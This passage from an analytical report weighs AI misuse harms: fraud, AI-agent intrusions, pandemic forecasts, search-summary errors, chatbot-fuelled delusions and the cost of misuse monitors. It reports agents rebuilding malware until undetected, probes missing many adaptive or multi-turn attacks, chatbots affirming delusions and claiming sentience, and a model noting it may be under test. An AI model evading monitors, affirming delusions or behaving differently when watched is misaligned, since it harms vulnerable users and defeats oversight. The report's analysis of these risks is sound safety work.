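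Banks' defenses explain the same pattern, though. When a criminal sends a fake invoice in a supplier's name, the bank can warn the customer that the name on the account doesn't match. That check doesn't help when the victim knows whose account it is and wants to pay. UK Finance also records a loss only when somebody confirms the fraud, which can take years for investment and romance scams, so some of the 2025 losses come from scams that began when AI models were much weaker.

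Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, tried a more direct comparison by looking for payments linking scam operations to companies that sell AI tools. Operations with such links took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for those without, Tom's Hardware reported. Their daily revenue was $4,838, compared with $518. Chainalysis wrote that the figures suggest "higher operational efficiency and potentially broader victim reach", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses*.

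But successful gangs have more money to spend on tools, and that alone could produce the gap. Suppose 100 large gangs take $4 million each, 900 small ones take $500,000 each, and AI makes no difference to any of them. If half of the large gangs and 2% of the small ones buy AI tools, the buyers will average about $3.1 million and the others about $690,000, which is the same ratio of 4.5 that Chainalysis found.

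The comparison could also miss some of AI's effect. A gang that uses a free open-weight model, or pays for ChatGPT with a bank card, leaves no link for Chainalysis to find, so it is counted among the operations without AI. Marrinan (2026) points out in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that tracing firms miss other links too, because they report only what they can establish with more than 99% accuracy. A useful test would follow the same gangs before and after they bought AI tools and compare them with similar gangs that didn't.

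### Where the money is lost

A small number of victims account for most of the reported losses. The averages below come from dividing the FBI's losses by its complaints.

| Crime, 2025 | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
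| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $0.22 billion | $1,130 |

Investment fraud and business email compromise made up less than 10% of complaints and 56% of losses. Phishing and spoofing were the most common complaints but accounted for only 1% of losses. The 1% figure somewhat understates losses from phishing, because the FBI files each complaint under a single crime, and a phishing email may have given a criminal the password for a much larger theft.

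Losses in the FTC's data are similarly concentrated. About half of the money people reported losing in 2025 went to investment scams. Scammers most often made contact by text message, but the largest total losses began on social media, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. The FTC found that losses above $100,000 drove most of the fourfold increase in older adults' reported losses between 2020 and 2024. The median reported loss was far smaller, at a little above $1,600 even among people aged 80 and over.

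Multiplying the number of AI-written messages by an average loss would therefore give a very inaccurate estimate of total losses, because the messages that are cheapest to send in bulk don't account for most of the money lost. Cheap models may still help investment scammers find victims. A scammer who contacts ten times as many people might find several more who can lose $100,000, and a few such victims would add more to total losses than thousands of people who lose $50 each.

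### Severe attacks

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The theft was about seven times as large as all AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025, and equal to the losses from about 53,000 average investment frauds.

Accounts differ on how much of the $6.3 billion to attribute to AI. Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool, according to a November report in Futurism. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the tool was Binance's own and the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI.

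The marginal harm of AI is the full $6.3 billion if the thieves could not have succeeded without the tool, but close to zero if they would have found another way in a few weeks later. North Korea's record points toward the lower end, because the FBI also held it responsible for stealing $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025, when AI models were much weaker. On Segal's account, the attackers exploited a model that the victim had already connected to its own systems. A company might use a cheap model for that, whereas the usual picture of severe misuse is a criminal getting help from a very capable one.

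Official statistics capture losses from severe attacks poorly. The FBI's total for ransomware, which locks a victim's computers until someone pays, was only $32 million in 2025. That total leaves out lost business, wages and repairs, and some victims gave no figure. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and their recorded losses were zero. By contrast, the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that one cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 cost the British economy £1.9 billion, about one and a half times the losses from all UK payment fraud that year. The estimate indicates how bad such attacks can be, but it does not measure AI's part in them.

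Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report describes severe intrusions in which AI did much of the work, including some by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it. The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and reached airline systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One affiliate broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all of the work when the same affiliate collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours.

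A Russian espionage operation targeted more than 20 organizations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware, then altered and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. The operators also stole plans and software from drone manufacturers and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency.

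Anthropic gives no financial losses for these cases, and stolen records are hard to price. Suppose criminals stole 3 million card records and used one in a hundred, with each use causing the average British card loss of £158. The direct loss would be under £5 million, although ransoms and repairs could easily cost more. The value of stolen drone designs to an army at war can't sensibly be expressed in money. Losses from card records stolen in an intrusion can also appear later in the fraud statistics, so including them in both channels would count them twice.

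Anthropic found none of this hacking on Fable or Mythos, so severe harm doesn't require a developer's most expensive model. Language models also didn't produce all of the volume in these attacks. One ShinyHunters affiliate downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used an ordinary scanning program to search them for passwords and keys.

Anthropic thinks campaigns like these would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. It is well placed to see what its models did, but it can't observe what the same people would have managed without them. ShinyHunters, for example, was already known for large data thefts.

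### A year of banned hacking accounts

Anthropic has also tried to measure whether hackers are using its models for more dangerous work. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat posed by the user, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact.

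The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Users shifted from preparing attacks toward working inside networks they had already entered. Requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%, while searches for accounts on a victim's systems rose by 8.9%.

A higher share of risky accounts doesn't necessarily mean more attacks. The same hundred risky accounts would be 33% of 300 accounts but 56% of 179. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to analyze, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also depends partly on Anthropic's own classifiers. Because its components are added together, an account can score highly even if nobody has been harmed. The researchers present the score as a measure of how concerning a case is, and it doesn't predict whether an attack will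 succeed.

Their findings do suggest that activity is a poor measure of danger. The number of hacking techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27). An espionage campaign from November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 while using 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Its operators had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out successive stages of the attack on its own. The strongest sign of a high-risk user was moving from one computer to another within a victim's network, which only 54 of the 832 did.

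Guru and colleagues don't divide the accounts by model, so the study can't show whether the danger from small models is growing faster than the danger from large ones. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

### Forecasts of a man-made pandemic

There has been no AI-assisted pandemic to measure, so any figure for this risk is a forecast. The best-known forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict future events. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records.

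The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems. Most experts didn't expect models to do this before 2030, but testing suggested that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert thought that strong safeguards on models, combined with mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, would bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

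The AI-related increase is therefore 1.2 percentage points a year without the extra safeguards and 0.1 points with them. Multiplying each increase by the average number of deaths in such an epidemic gives the expected deaths per year. The survey gives only a minimum of 100,000 deaths, and the larger death tolls below are assumptions.

| Average deaths per epidemic | Forecast extra deaths per year, without safeguards | Forecast extra deaths per year, with safeguards |
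|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 million | 120,000 | 10,000 |

These are averages over many possible futures. In nearly every one of those years, nobody dies in such an epidemic.

There are good reasons to doubt the forecasts. Nobody has a track record of predicting man-made pandemics, because there are almost no cases to learn from. A model that answers virologists' questions well may still not enable a novice to grow and spread a virus, which takes equipment, materials and manual skill. The experts' error about timing shows that they underestimated AI progress, but it is weak evidence about whether 1.5% is too high or too low. The median also doesn't show how much the experts disagree. If a few experts rightly put the risk at 10% or more, the mean forecast would be higher than the median and a better guide to expected deaths.

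We can't settle this quickly from experience, because even if the chance of such an epidemic is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance that a decade will pass without one.

### Comparing the totals

Pandemic deaths occur worldwide, so the comparison needs a worldwide figure for fraud. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud detection software, estimates that consumers worldwide lost £430 billion to fraud in 2025 (about $570 billion at $1.33 to the pound), according to the foreword to UK Finance's report. The company benefits from fraud looking like a large problem, but its estimate is at least compatible with the adjusted American ones.

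Comparing deaths with financial losses also requires putting a dollar value on preventing a death. American regulators have recently used about $13 million. Using that figure worldwide values all lives equally, although people in poorer countries can pay far less to reduce their own risk. A lower figure would reduce the estimated pandemic losses proportionally.

The next table gives the average death toll at which the expected cost of the pandemic risk equals the losses from AI-caused fraud. Above that toll, the pandemic risk has the larger expected cost.

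| Share of fraud caused by AI | AI-caused losses per year | Break-even deaths, without safeguards | Break-even deaths, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5.7 billion | 37,000 | 440,000 |
| 5% | $29 billion | 180,000 | 2.2 million |
| 50% | $285 billion | 1.8 million | 22 million |

In the first row, the pandemic risk without safeguards is always larger, because the forecasts cover only epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. In the last row, fraud is larger unless the average epidemic kills millions. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021.

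Changing the assumed average death toll could most easily reverse the ranking, and that average depends largely on a few very bad outcomes. Suppose nine in ten such epidemics kill 100,000 people and one in ten kills 20 million. The average is then about 2.1 million. If AI causes 5% of fraud and there are no extra safeguards, the expected loss from pandemics would be more than eleven times the loss from that fraud. If the safeguards worked as well as the experts expected, the two losses would be about equal. Without the one-in-ten disaster, the loss from fraud would be larger in both cases.

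Actual safeguards probably fall somewhere between the two safeguard columns. The big developers' weapons filters don't cover open-weight models, and many countries don't require checks on DNA orders.

Someone who gives the pandemic forecasts no weight will usually put mass fraud first. If AI were entirely to blame for a theft as large as Binance's every year, the losses would equal 1.1% of worldwide fraud, so AI would have to cause more than that share of fraud for fraud losses to be larger. The true threshold is higher because severe cyberattacks also do damage that nobody adds up properly, but AI would not have to cause a very large share of fraud to exceed it. This ranking also has the advantage of being based on losses that people have already suffered. UK Finance describes victims whose mental health suffers, and many are older people who can't earn back their savings.

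Still, giving the forecasts no weight amounts to assuming that the probability is close to zero, and the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. Fraud losses can also sometimes be reversed, unlike deaths in a pandemic. Some of the stolen money still exists in someone else's hands, and a bank can sometimes repay the victim. In the first year of new British rules, banks reimbursed 88% of the authorised fraud losses that the rules covered. The harm doesn't disappear, because the bank then bears the cost, but it doesn't ruin one household.

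On these numbers, the expected harm from a pandemic is probably larger than the expected harm from AI-caused fraud if safeguards are weak, and could be smaller if they are strong. In any given year, though, most of the actual harm will very likely come from fraud. A developer deciding how to spend next year's safety budget and a government insuring against disaster could reasonably differ in how much weight they give to expected harm and to the harm most likely in a given year.

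Neither total comes entirely from one tier of models. The fraud figures cover every model that scammers use. If small models account for only a fifth of AI-caused fraud, comparing their share with the whole pandemic risk lowers each break-even death toll by four fifths. But some of the pandemic risk now comes from small models too. Haiku 5.5, which is sold at a small-tier price, has reached Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, so a failure of its weapons filters could add to the risk of a severe attack.

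## Errors and distressed users at large scale

AI can also cause harm that nobody intends. Someone may ask an ordinary question and get a wrong answer, or describe a delusion to a chatbot that agrees with it.

### Wrong answers in Google search

The New York Times had the AI startup Oumi test the summaries in Google's AI Overviews using SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with known answers. In October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the summaries, 85% were correct, compared with 91% in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*.

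Google responded that the study had "serious holes". The choice of questions is an obvious weakness. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that its models of the time had trouble with, so they are probably harder than most of what people type into Google. Each question also has one short answer, so the test doesn't cover searches where a summary could get every detail right and still mislead. Because Google hasn't disclosed the size of the model, nobody outside the company can tell which tier of model made these errors.

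News reports estimated very different totals of wrong answers from the same error rate and the same figure of 5 trillion Google searches a year. TechSpot reported more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, which assumes that every search produces a summary. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gave 225 billion a year, which implies that about half of searches do. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) audited 55,393 searches and found summaries on only 13.7% of them, but on 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

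| Basis of the estimate | Searches with a summary | Error rate | Wrong summaries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechSpot | All | 10% | 57 million |
| Chandler | About half | 9% | 26 million |
| Share found in the audit | 13.7% | 9% | 7 million |

The lowest of the three estimates is probably the best, and it is still about 170 million wrong summaries a day. It could be much too high or much too low, because the audit's searches may not match what people look up and the error rate comes from unusually hard questions.

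Errors have also become harder for readers to catch. The linked pages didn't fully support 37% of correct summaries with Gemini 2 and 56% with Gemini 3. So although accuracy improved, the share of all summaries that were both correct and fully supported by their linked pages fell from about 54% to 40%.

### When a wrong answer hurts someone

Most wrong summaries presumably do little damage, but health is the clearest exception. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's AI Overviews had included advice that people with pancreatic cancer should avoid high-fat foods. Specialists called this the opposite of the right advice, because patients who can't keep their weight up may not tolerate treatment. Other summaries gave "normal" ranges for liver tests that could have reassured someone with serious liver disease. Google then removed the summaries for some liver-test searches, but the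 newspaper found slightly different wordings still produced them.

A correction like that one protects everyone who types the same question, which in a system this large could be a million people. But rare questions and unusual wordings get no such attention, and nobody reports most of the errors in the answers to them.

Some errors do harm slowly. *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026) describes one such harm, which no single reader would notice. At least one court, in Germany, has held Google liable for false AI summaries (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*). A developer that has to pay for its errors has more reason to reduce them as volume grows.

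No one has measured what share of wrong summaries leads to serious harm, and the total harm depends almost entirely on that share. At 7 million wrong summaries an hour, one serious injury per million wrong summaries would mean about 62,000 injuries a year, while one per billion would mean about 62.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the first estimates of how many users appear to be in serious distress. In a given week, around 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, around 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some users more than once.

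The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted the first two rates into 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, which corresponds to 800 million users. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the rates haven't changed, they correspond to at least 630,000 and 1.35 million people a week. OpenAI gave no new rates in that update or in a longer one in May.

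Even a low rate of false alarms can distort the estimates because the signs are so rare. OpenAI warns that its detection has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. Suppose 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds all of them but also flags one in 2,000 of everyone else. It would flag 0.07% of users, most of whom would show no such signs. OpenAI doesn't publish its detector's error rates, so outsiders can't tell how much it has corrected for false alarms.

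One would expect ChatGPT to have large numbers of distressed users even if it had no effect on anybody. In US government surveys, more than 1% of adults report having made a suicide plan in the past year. Among 800 million people, a rate of 1% is 8 million a year, or about 150,000 in an average week even if each episode lasted only a week. Many people also turn to a chatbot because they are already in trouble.

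A better measure of possible harm would be how often the model answers these people badly. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update cut the rate of inadequate replies by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject. It didn't publish the starting rate, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. In DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a former OpenAI safety lead complained that without historical figures for distress among users, the public can't see whether things have improved.

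OpenAI reported that in its own tests, the updated model gave acceptable replies in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77%. OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, so it would be a mistake to multiply the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people.

For a long time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for self-harm or psychological distress, according to a New York Times account reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Safety researchers who had studied heavy users with MIT suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the idea made no progress for months, according to the copy of the article posted by the MIT Media Lab.

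OpenAI has since added break reminders and alerts to parents. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) also describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. These notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm tests on GPT‑5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The alerts may be less dependable. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on their failures in October.

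### Telling harm from distress

There is good evidence that chatbots sometimes agree with delusions, but much weaker evidence about how often this makes anyone ill. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and this was much more common in longer conversations. Long conversations could cause the delusions, but they could also result from them, since people in a manic episode may talk all night.

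Individual cases have the same ambiguity. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions and hallucinations after exchanging thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had not slept at all for a week. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who had a drug-induced episode during which a chatbot contradicted medical advice. The chatbot may well have made his episode worse, but it probably didn't start it.

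The largest clinical count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, they report finding 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis. In 18 of these cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify symptoms that had begun to appear. It seemed to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three cases.

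Staff happened to write down these 28 cases, so the real number is probably higher. Bergson and colleagues think their rate "converges" with OpenAI's, but theirs counts apparent harm among patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's counts possible symptoms among users in one week. Bergson and colleagues also say that their study can't establish cause.

A randomized experiment could show whether chatbots raise the rate of psychosis, but it would have to be very large. Suppose 30 people in 100,000 develop psychosis in a year without chatbots, and chatbots raise that rate by a fifth. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 1.4 million people with access to a chatbot and another 1.4 million without.

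Only an AI company could easily run a trial on that scale. If OpenAI gave a new model to a randomly chosen half of its users a few months before the other half, any later difference in signs of crisis would have to come from the model. This would compare two models, so it wouldn't show how using a chatbot compares with not using one. Ideally, the outcome data would come from health records, with users' consent, because a model can change what people tell it without changing how they feel. For smaller groups, Bergson and colleagues recommend tracking patients and their chat logs over time, which would at least show whether the symptoms or the conversations came first.

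As a purely invented example, if ChatGPT's replies led each week to one additional suicide for every 10,000 users who show signs of planning one, the 1.35 million such users a week would imply about 7,000 additional deaths a year. At the $13 million per life used earlier, that is a loss of $91 billion, more than three times the estimated losses if AI causes 5% of the world's fraud. If the replies instead prevented one suicide per 10,000, the benefit would be just as large. Current evidence doesn't show whether they cause more suicides than they prevent.

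### Whether small models do worse

Small models make more factual errors because they have fewer parameters in which to store rare facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses obscure facts to estimate model sizes, shows that smaller models score lower than larger ones from the same company. Mistral's large model, for example, scored 56% and its small one 49%. Giving a model web pages to read, as Google does for its search summaries, should narrow that gap.

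Giving a model the relevant text doesn't help if the model misreads it. In a test for social bias, Anthropic gave three Claude models questions whose answers were clear from an accompanying text. Opus 4.1 got 9.3% wrong, Sonnet 4.5 got 17.8% wrong and Haiku 4.5 got 28.8% wrong, slightly worse than the older Haiku 3.5. This should worry anyone who uses small models to extract facts from documents, although the test questions were designed to elicit stereotyped answers, unlike ordinary documents such as receipts.

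*Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a reliability test that poses each question several times, shows that reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model.

| Model and effort setting | Correct on one try | Correct on all four tries | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 82.2% | 73.4% | 861 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, low | 58.5% | 41.4% | 840 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, minimal | 37.9% | 20.8% | 0 |
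| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum | 83.6% | 76.3% | 13,351 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, low | 68.7% | 53.9% | 752 |

At Haiku's list price, the reasoning for a million of these questions would cost about $6,700 at maximum effort and $380 at low effort. Maximum effort would avoid roughly 149,000 errors, at about 4 cents each. That is well worth paying for a medical question, but a company that sorts millions of emails will often choose low effort, and high-volume users have the strongest reason to save money. A developer's published accuracy may therefore be higher than the accuracy most customers get.

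On the limited evidence available, small models don't seem to handle distress any worse than large ones. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions with chatbots. The researchers replayed each conversation up to one of the user's messages, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to judge that reply.

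| Share of replies | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Delusional content, GPT-5.4 family | mini 11.2%, nano 18.0% | GPT-5.4 15.6% |
| Delusional content, Gemini 2.5 | Flash-Lite 56.0% | Pro 64.1% |
| Personal or romantic attachment, Claude | Haiku 4.5 13.6% | Opus 4.7 27.0% |

The smaller model did better in three of these four comparisons, but model size didn't reliably predict the results across the whole study. Relying on one measure can also be misleading. The small open-weight Qwen3.5-9B had one of the lowest rates of delusional content, but it discouraged users from harming themselves or others in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

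Conversation length had a clearer effect. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, rising to 41.1% when 350 earlier messages were added. The data came from only 18 people, and the judge matched human ratings 78% of the time, so small differences between models are weak evidence. The test also can't show how a user would have responded to the new replies.

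Anthropic's own audit of Haiku 4.5 had similar results. Another Claude model tried to draw out bad behavior, including encouragement of users' delusions, in 830 varied conversations. Haiku 4.5 scored slightly better than the larger Sonnet 4.5 on the overall measure of misaligned behavior, which covers both helping people do harm and doing harm unprompted. In separate tests, Haiku 4.5 offered crisis hotlines more consistently than its predecessor.

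In about 9% of the audited conversations, however, Haiku 4.5 wrote that it might be in a test, and models may behave better than usual in conversations they treat as tests. Anthropic also assessed Haiku 4.5 less extensively than its frontier models and isn't confident that it actually behaves better than Sonnet. The audit is still decent evidence that it doesn't behave much worse.

### Benefits at the same volume

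If 91% of AI Overviews are correct, Google delivers about ten right answers for every wrong one. A fair total should count both and compare them with what people would otherwise have found. The Decoder notes that Oumi didn't test whether ordinary search results would have served users better. Suppose people reading those results would have reached the right answer 88% of the time. Then the summaries would have left searchers slightly worse informed in October 2025 and slightly better informed in February 2026, after the model's accuracy rose by six points. At Google's volume, even these small differences would add up to a very large harm or benefit.

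The same applies to fraud. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to check suspected scams millions of times a month. If one check in a thousand stops a $500 loss, each million checks saves $500,000. The task is also short and simple enough for a small model to do for a fraction of a cent, which makes this protection available to people who would never pay for it.

But a checking tool can be fooled, and people who trust it may then lose more. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports the FBI's allegation that an Oregon man posed as an NFL player and used false AI Overviews to back up his story. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. Preventing 2,600 losses of $500 each would save the same amount.

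## What it costs to monitor every call and account

A developer can look for abuse in each call as it happens, or in the behavior of an account over time. Checking every call takes computing power, which is a serious expense when the calls themselves are nearly free. Watching accounts takes much less computing power, but the developer has to keep records about its customers and sometimes find out who they are.

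### Layers of checks

The most direct check is a second language model that reads the request and the answer and scores them against a written policy. Anthropic can run several such classifiers at once, each for a different kind of harm, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Each classifier has to read whatever the main model reads, so it is expensive to run if it is anywhere near the main model's size.

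A cascade costs less because a cheap first check looks at all the traffic and passes only doubtful calls to a more accurate, more expensive one. The first check can raise many false alarms without annoying anyone, because each one uses some computing power but doesn't cause a refusal.

The first check that takes the least computation is a probe, a tiny classifier that OpenAI calls an activation classifier. It reads internal numbers that the model already computes, so it adds very little arithmetic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe on a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model. The probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

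Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes offline classifiers, which run after the call and can be more accurate than real-time ones because no user is waiting for them. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials, and offers rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 for reports of jailbreaks that work across many questions about weapons. These last two measures cost roughly the same whether a model answers a million calls or a billion, so their cost per call is lowest on the most heavily used models.

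Human review is the most expensive layer of monitoring. Anthropic uses it to vet customers with a legitimate need for a model without the weapons filters, and to confirm some automated findings before it bans an account.

Some harms can be detected with a much simpler check. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the US clearinghouse for child abuse material, and 12,614 of them came from comparing uploads with a database of known images. This matching is cheap and rarely wrong, but it wouldn't catch much fraud, because a model can word the same scam in many ways.

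### Overhead, false alarms and robustness

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first published system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the successor to its earlier classifiers adds about 1% to compute when applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. A probe screens every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the final score combines the results of both. Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three earlier ones, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid people to try to break each system and counted the attacks that got answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

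| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Real requests refused | Serious failures per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% | 1.9 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.9 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.5 |

The savings are large and probably real. The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure comes from a single serious failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate of the two designs above it, one would expect fewer than two failures in that many attempts, so chance could easily explain the difference. Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% also came before the newest design, which refuses slightly more than the two before it.

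Google DeepMind found similar savings in monitoring for hacking. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models instructed to look for misuse. A probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary coding requests | False alarms, harmless security questions | Misses, short attacks | Misses, attacks spread over several turns |
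|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 27.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% |

The probe did at least as well as Flash-Lite in every column, so using a small language model as a monitor would have cost far more without improving accuracy. The probe missed about twice as many attacks that developed over a conversation as Flash did. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower overall error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini products.

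Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had adapted to avoid detection, and Flash missed 21%.

These comparisons mostly estimate cost from arithmetic, so they leave out the delays a probe causes in a busy system. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) measured those delays on Beam, a large model made by their company, Reflection AI. The system held back each token until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, a probe that shared the model's four graphics processors cut output by 4.8% and raised the typical wait for the first token from 288 to 385 milliseconds.

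The probe's arithmetic alone should have caused a loss of about 0.002%, so nearly all of the 4.8% loss came from scheduling and waiting. Giving the probe a fifth processor cut the loss to 0.6%, the figure in the paper's summary, but required 25% more hardware. Unless the extra processor can serve several copies of the model, accepting the 4.8% loss is cheaper.

The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in long agent sessions, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a much larger model given the same text. It flagged 5.4% of that test's harmless sessions, which were deliberately difficult, but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. In replays of recorded attacks on Beam, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, so the improvement in practice would probably be smaller.

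Thorough monitoring can still take a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's newest monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. Probes check every token a model writes and pass concerns to AI investigators, which examine the full sequence of activity. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work.

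That figure covers OpenAI's own training and testing, where the danger is that the model itself will break out or steal data. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this overhead. OpenAI also runs a parallel system, "with significant compute cost", to monitor customers' use of Astra with tools. If that cost were also 20%, monitoring a typical Astra call would cost about 16 times the full price of the same call to Luna.

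### The same check on a cheap call

The typical GPT-4o mini call described earlier cost about $0.0003 at the model's launch prices. A check that costs $0.0001 would raise that cost by about a third, but would add only 0.2% to a long frontier call that costs 5 cents.

The problem has grown as prices have fallen. *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of malicious software packages, lists GPT-5 nano at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. The table shows the $0.0001 check applied to several models, with the same typical call in every row but the last.

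| Call | Price | Added by a $0.0001 check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | $0.00012 | 82% |
| Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $0.00022 | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini at launch | $0.00031 | 32% |
| Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | $0.0173 | 0.6% |
| Longer frontier call | $0.05 | 0.2% |

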